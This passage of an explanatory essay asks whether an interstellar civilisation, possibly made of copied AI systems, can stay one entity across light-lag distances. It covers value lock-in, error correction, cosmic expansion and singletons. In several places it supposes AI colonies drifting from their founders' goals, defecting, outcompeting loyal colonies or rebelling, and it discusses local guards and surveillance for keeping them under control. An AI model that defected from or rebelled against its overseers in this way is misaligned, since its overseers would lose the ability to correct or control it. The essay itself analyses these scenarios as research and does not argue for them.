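Slowing down puts a member of a civilisation at a disadvantage if others nearby don't slow down too. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, observes that in financial markets the fastest trader can sometimes take all the gains, which gives everyone a reason to speed up even at a high cost. The same could happen among AI systems. A civilisation could remain a single entity by thinking slowly only if it could already stop its members from speeding up, which takes either a controlling power or a rule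 that they all follow.

### Acting alike without talking

Parts of a civilisation that are much too far apart to think together could still follow one policy if they had agreed on it beforehand. Similarly, two friends who lose each other in a crowd can both go to the station clock without exchanging a word, because they agreed that morning to meet there.

Suppose a civilisation sends copies of one AI to a thousand stars. All the copies have the same goals, so two copies facing the same choice will probably make the same decision. They also share rules to avoid interfering with each other. For example, an unclaimed star might go to the nearest colony, or to the older colony if two are equally near. Two colonies 50 light-years apart could then divide up the stars between them without conflict, even though each had only 50-year-old news of the other.

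These colonies would do fairly well on Dennett's test for an agent, because an observer could predict a lot about them by assuming that they had one set of goals. They would do badly on List's conditions, which also require a picture of the world, because they would have a thousand pictures, each up to date only about its own neighbourhood.

Human institutions have tried to fix their policies for ever, but founders die, successors have their own ideas, and readers reinterpret old texts. The most thorough argument that general AI could change this comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*. Lock-in is a state in which goals or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

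1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values without loss. It might even preserve the whole mind of someone who held them.
2. AI systems can carry out those values without ageing. If one starts to drift, its keepers can restore an earlier version, and they can put hard questions to a stored copy of the original mind.
3. An institution with no serious rivals can prevent most of the disasters and revolts that ended earlier regimes.

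They conclude that if the world's main economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They claim only that technology would allow this, not that it will happen or that it would be good.

It also fills a gap in Karnofsky's argument that values could be fixed for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said it rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later wrote the full report with two other people.

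### Copying errors

Random errors are the easiest threat to handle. Suppose a colony stores its policy in 10¹⁵ bits, about ten for every connection in a human brain, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year the colony compares its copies and corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. An error becomes permanent only if most copies of the same bit flip in the same year.

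| Copies kept | Wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | About half of them |
| 3 | 3 trillion |
| 5 | 10 million |
| 7 | 35 |
| 9 | Almost certainly none |

With nine copies, the chance of even one wrong bit is about one in 8,000. Each pair of extra copies cuts the expected number of errors by a factor of several hundred thousand, so a colony could add a large safety margin with only a few more copies.

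The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. A flaw in the program that compares the copies could corrupt all of them at once, and so could an intruder who knew how the program worked. If the designers described their goals badly, error correction would preserve the mistake.

### New situations, rivals and rebels

Perfect storage keeps the words of a policy fixed, but circumstances change. Suppose every colony runs the same program on the same values, under a policy of protecting all minds. One colony finds mats of microbes that exchange signals, studies them for a century and decides that they have a mind. Another finds similar mats, gets slightly different results and starts mining through them, while still obeying the policy.

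Each colony could put such questions to its own stored copy of the founders' mind, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. The copies would give identical answers to identical questions, but each colony would ask its own question, based on its own evidence, and could get a different answer. The colonies could consult each other first, but sending a question and getting a reply would take 2,000 years between colonies 1,000 light-years apart.

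Learning also conflicts with staying the same. A colony that keeps resetting its minds to an early version will not drift, but it may deal poorly with anything the founders never imagined. If it lets its minds learn, it could end up with different goals. It might let them learn facts but forbid them to change their values, though in people, at least, the two are hard to separate. For example, someone who learns that fish feel pain may stop wanting to go fishing.

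For a thousand colonies to have a 99 per cent chance of all keeping the policy for a million years, each colony's chance of breaking with it must be below about one in 100 billion a year. No human institution has come close to that reliability. The requirement is much looser if the civilisation can tolerate a few defections, which depends on what a defector can do.

A defector may be able to outcompete the loyal colonies. Suppose loyal colonies use so many resources on extra copies and guards that their probes travel at only 45 per cent of the speed of light, while a defector's travel at 50 per cent. If both set out for a region 10,000 light-years away, the defector arrives about 2,200 years earlier and has time to build defences. Hanson's worry about reckless settlers therefore also applies to the policy, and settling every star directly from home would again reduce the danger.

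A rebellion would also be hard to put down from a distance. News of a revolt in a colony at Proxima Centauri would take 4.25 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would need another 8.5 years to get there. If the rebels doubled their factories every year, they would have almost 7,000 times as many by the time the fleet arrived. If they thought a million times faster than people, they would have had the equivalent of nearly 13 million years of human thinking time.

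So every colony would need local guards who share the founders' goals and could stop a revolt on its first day. Exact copies of a trusted AI might never want to rebel, but a flaw in one could be a flaw in all of them. The main disagreement about lock-in over large distances is whether engineers can build minds that never change their goals. Someone who thinks they can should expect a common policy to last, while someone who thinks every mind that can handle surprises will eventually change should expect it to break up.

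### When a colony ends the singleton

By Bostrom's definition, whether a colony ends a singleton on Earth depends on how independent it is and how far it can reach.

Light lag alone doesn't make a colony independent. Letters between Madrid and Manila often took a year or more, yet Spain ruled the Philippines for over three centuries. A government on Earth could get an answer from Mars in under an hour, so it would be far better informed than Madrid was. Settlers who complained but still relied on Earth for chips or medicine would remain part of the singleton. The singleton would end once they could feed, arm and repair themselves and Earth could no longer overrule them, even if the two governments were on excellent terms.

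Proxima Centauri is a harder case because a colony there could attack the Earth, but the Earth couldn't supervise it from home. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would arrive in eight and a half years. A singleton that founded the colony would therefore risk creating a rival that could destroy it, unless it sent reliable guards or the colony kept the same values. In the second case, it might survive as a singleton united by shared values. Bostrom suggests that good enough surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable, but between stars the surveillance would have to be local to work in time.

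This gives a singleton a reason to stay at home, or to forbid colonies altogether. A civilisation could therefore find it harder to be both interstellar and a single power than to be only one of these.

Bostrom also points out that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. The difficult distances are those at which two civilisations are close enough to fight but too far apart to govern each other. These distances extend across the whole Galaxy if its inhabitants can build probes as good as the ones Armstrong and Sandberg describe.

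### Regions that lose contact for good

At much greater distances, whether the parts can stay in contact depends on how the universe expands. *Vacuum Energy in Modern Cosmology* (2022) explains that more observers come into contact over time if the expansion is slowing down, but observers who were once in contact later lose it if the expansion is speeding up. The expansion is now speeding up because of what astronomers call dark energy.

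The space between two distant galaxies keeps growing while a signal travels between them, and it grows faster the farther apart they are. Beyond a certain distance, the gap ahead of the signal grows faster than light can close it, so the signal never arrives. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon, and for a signal sent today it lies about 17 billion light-years away. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) works out which events can still affect a common future even though the universe's expansion is accelerating. The answer depends on how fast the universe is expanding and how much matter, radiation and dark energy it contains.

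Suppose one civilisation has settled two galaxies that are 100 million light-years apart and not held together by gravity. If dark energy stays constant, the distance between them will eventually double about every 12 billion years, and after roughly 90 billion years a signal sent from one will never reach the other. Two-way conversation will end about 12 billion years earlier, because a question sent after that point could arrive but the reply would never get back.

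*A Cosmic Archipelago* quotes Arthur Eddington, who in 1931 already expected the universe to become "virtually a number of disconnected universes". But gravity holds each galaxy and its closest neighbours together, so cosmic expansion will not separate the Sun from Proxima Centauri or the Milky Way from Andromeda. Expansion therefore sets no limit on a civilisation that only spreads between stars. One that spreads to distant galaxies will eventually split into pieces that can never affect one another again, and by Bostrom's definition each piece could then have its own singleton.

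### What survives at each distance

The kinds of unity fail in a fairly clear order as distance grows. A shared mind fails first, then a plan that everyone keeps up to date, then central control. A common policy can last longest because it doesn't need signals between the parts.

| Distance | One mind | One agent with a shared, current plan | One controlling power | One policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
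| A planet | Possible, near the limit for human speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The solar system | Only if a second of thinking takes hours or days | Yes, if local parts deal with emergencies | Yes | Yes |
| Nearby stars | Only if a second of thinking takes centuries | Only for plans that can wait decades | Only with reliable guards in every colony | Yes, if the copies don't drift |
| Across the Galaxy | Only if a second of thinking takes millions of years | Hardly, since a question and its answer take up to 200,000 years | As for nearby stars, with many more colonies to guard | As for nearby stars, but harder to check |
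| Beyond the event horizon | No | No | No | Perhaps, but nobody could ever check |

These answers assume minds that work at about human speed. For minds a million times faster, the maximum distances for thinking together and for keeping a plan up to date are a million times shorter, so a civilisation spread across the Earth could have one government but could not think as a single mind.

Whether a thousand colonies with one policy are one entity depends on whether shared goals are enough to unite them. They would count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense of the word, but under List's conditions they are a thousand agents that happen to agree, and they would keep agreeing only as long as each one independently stayed the same.
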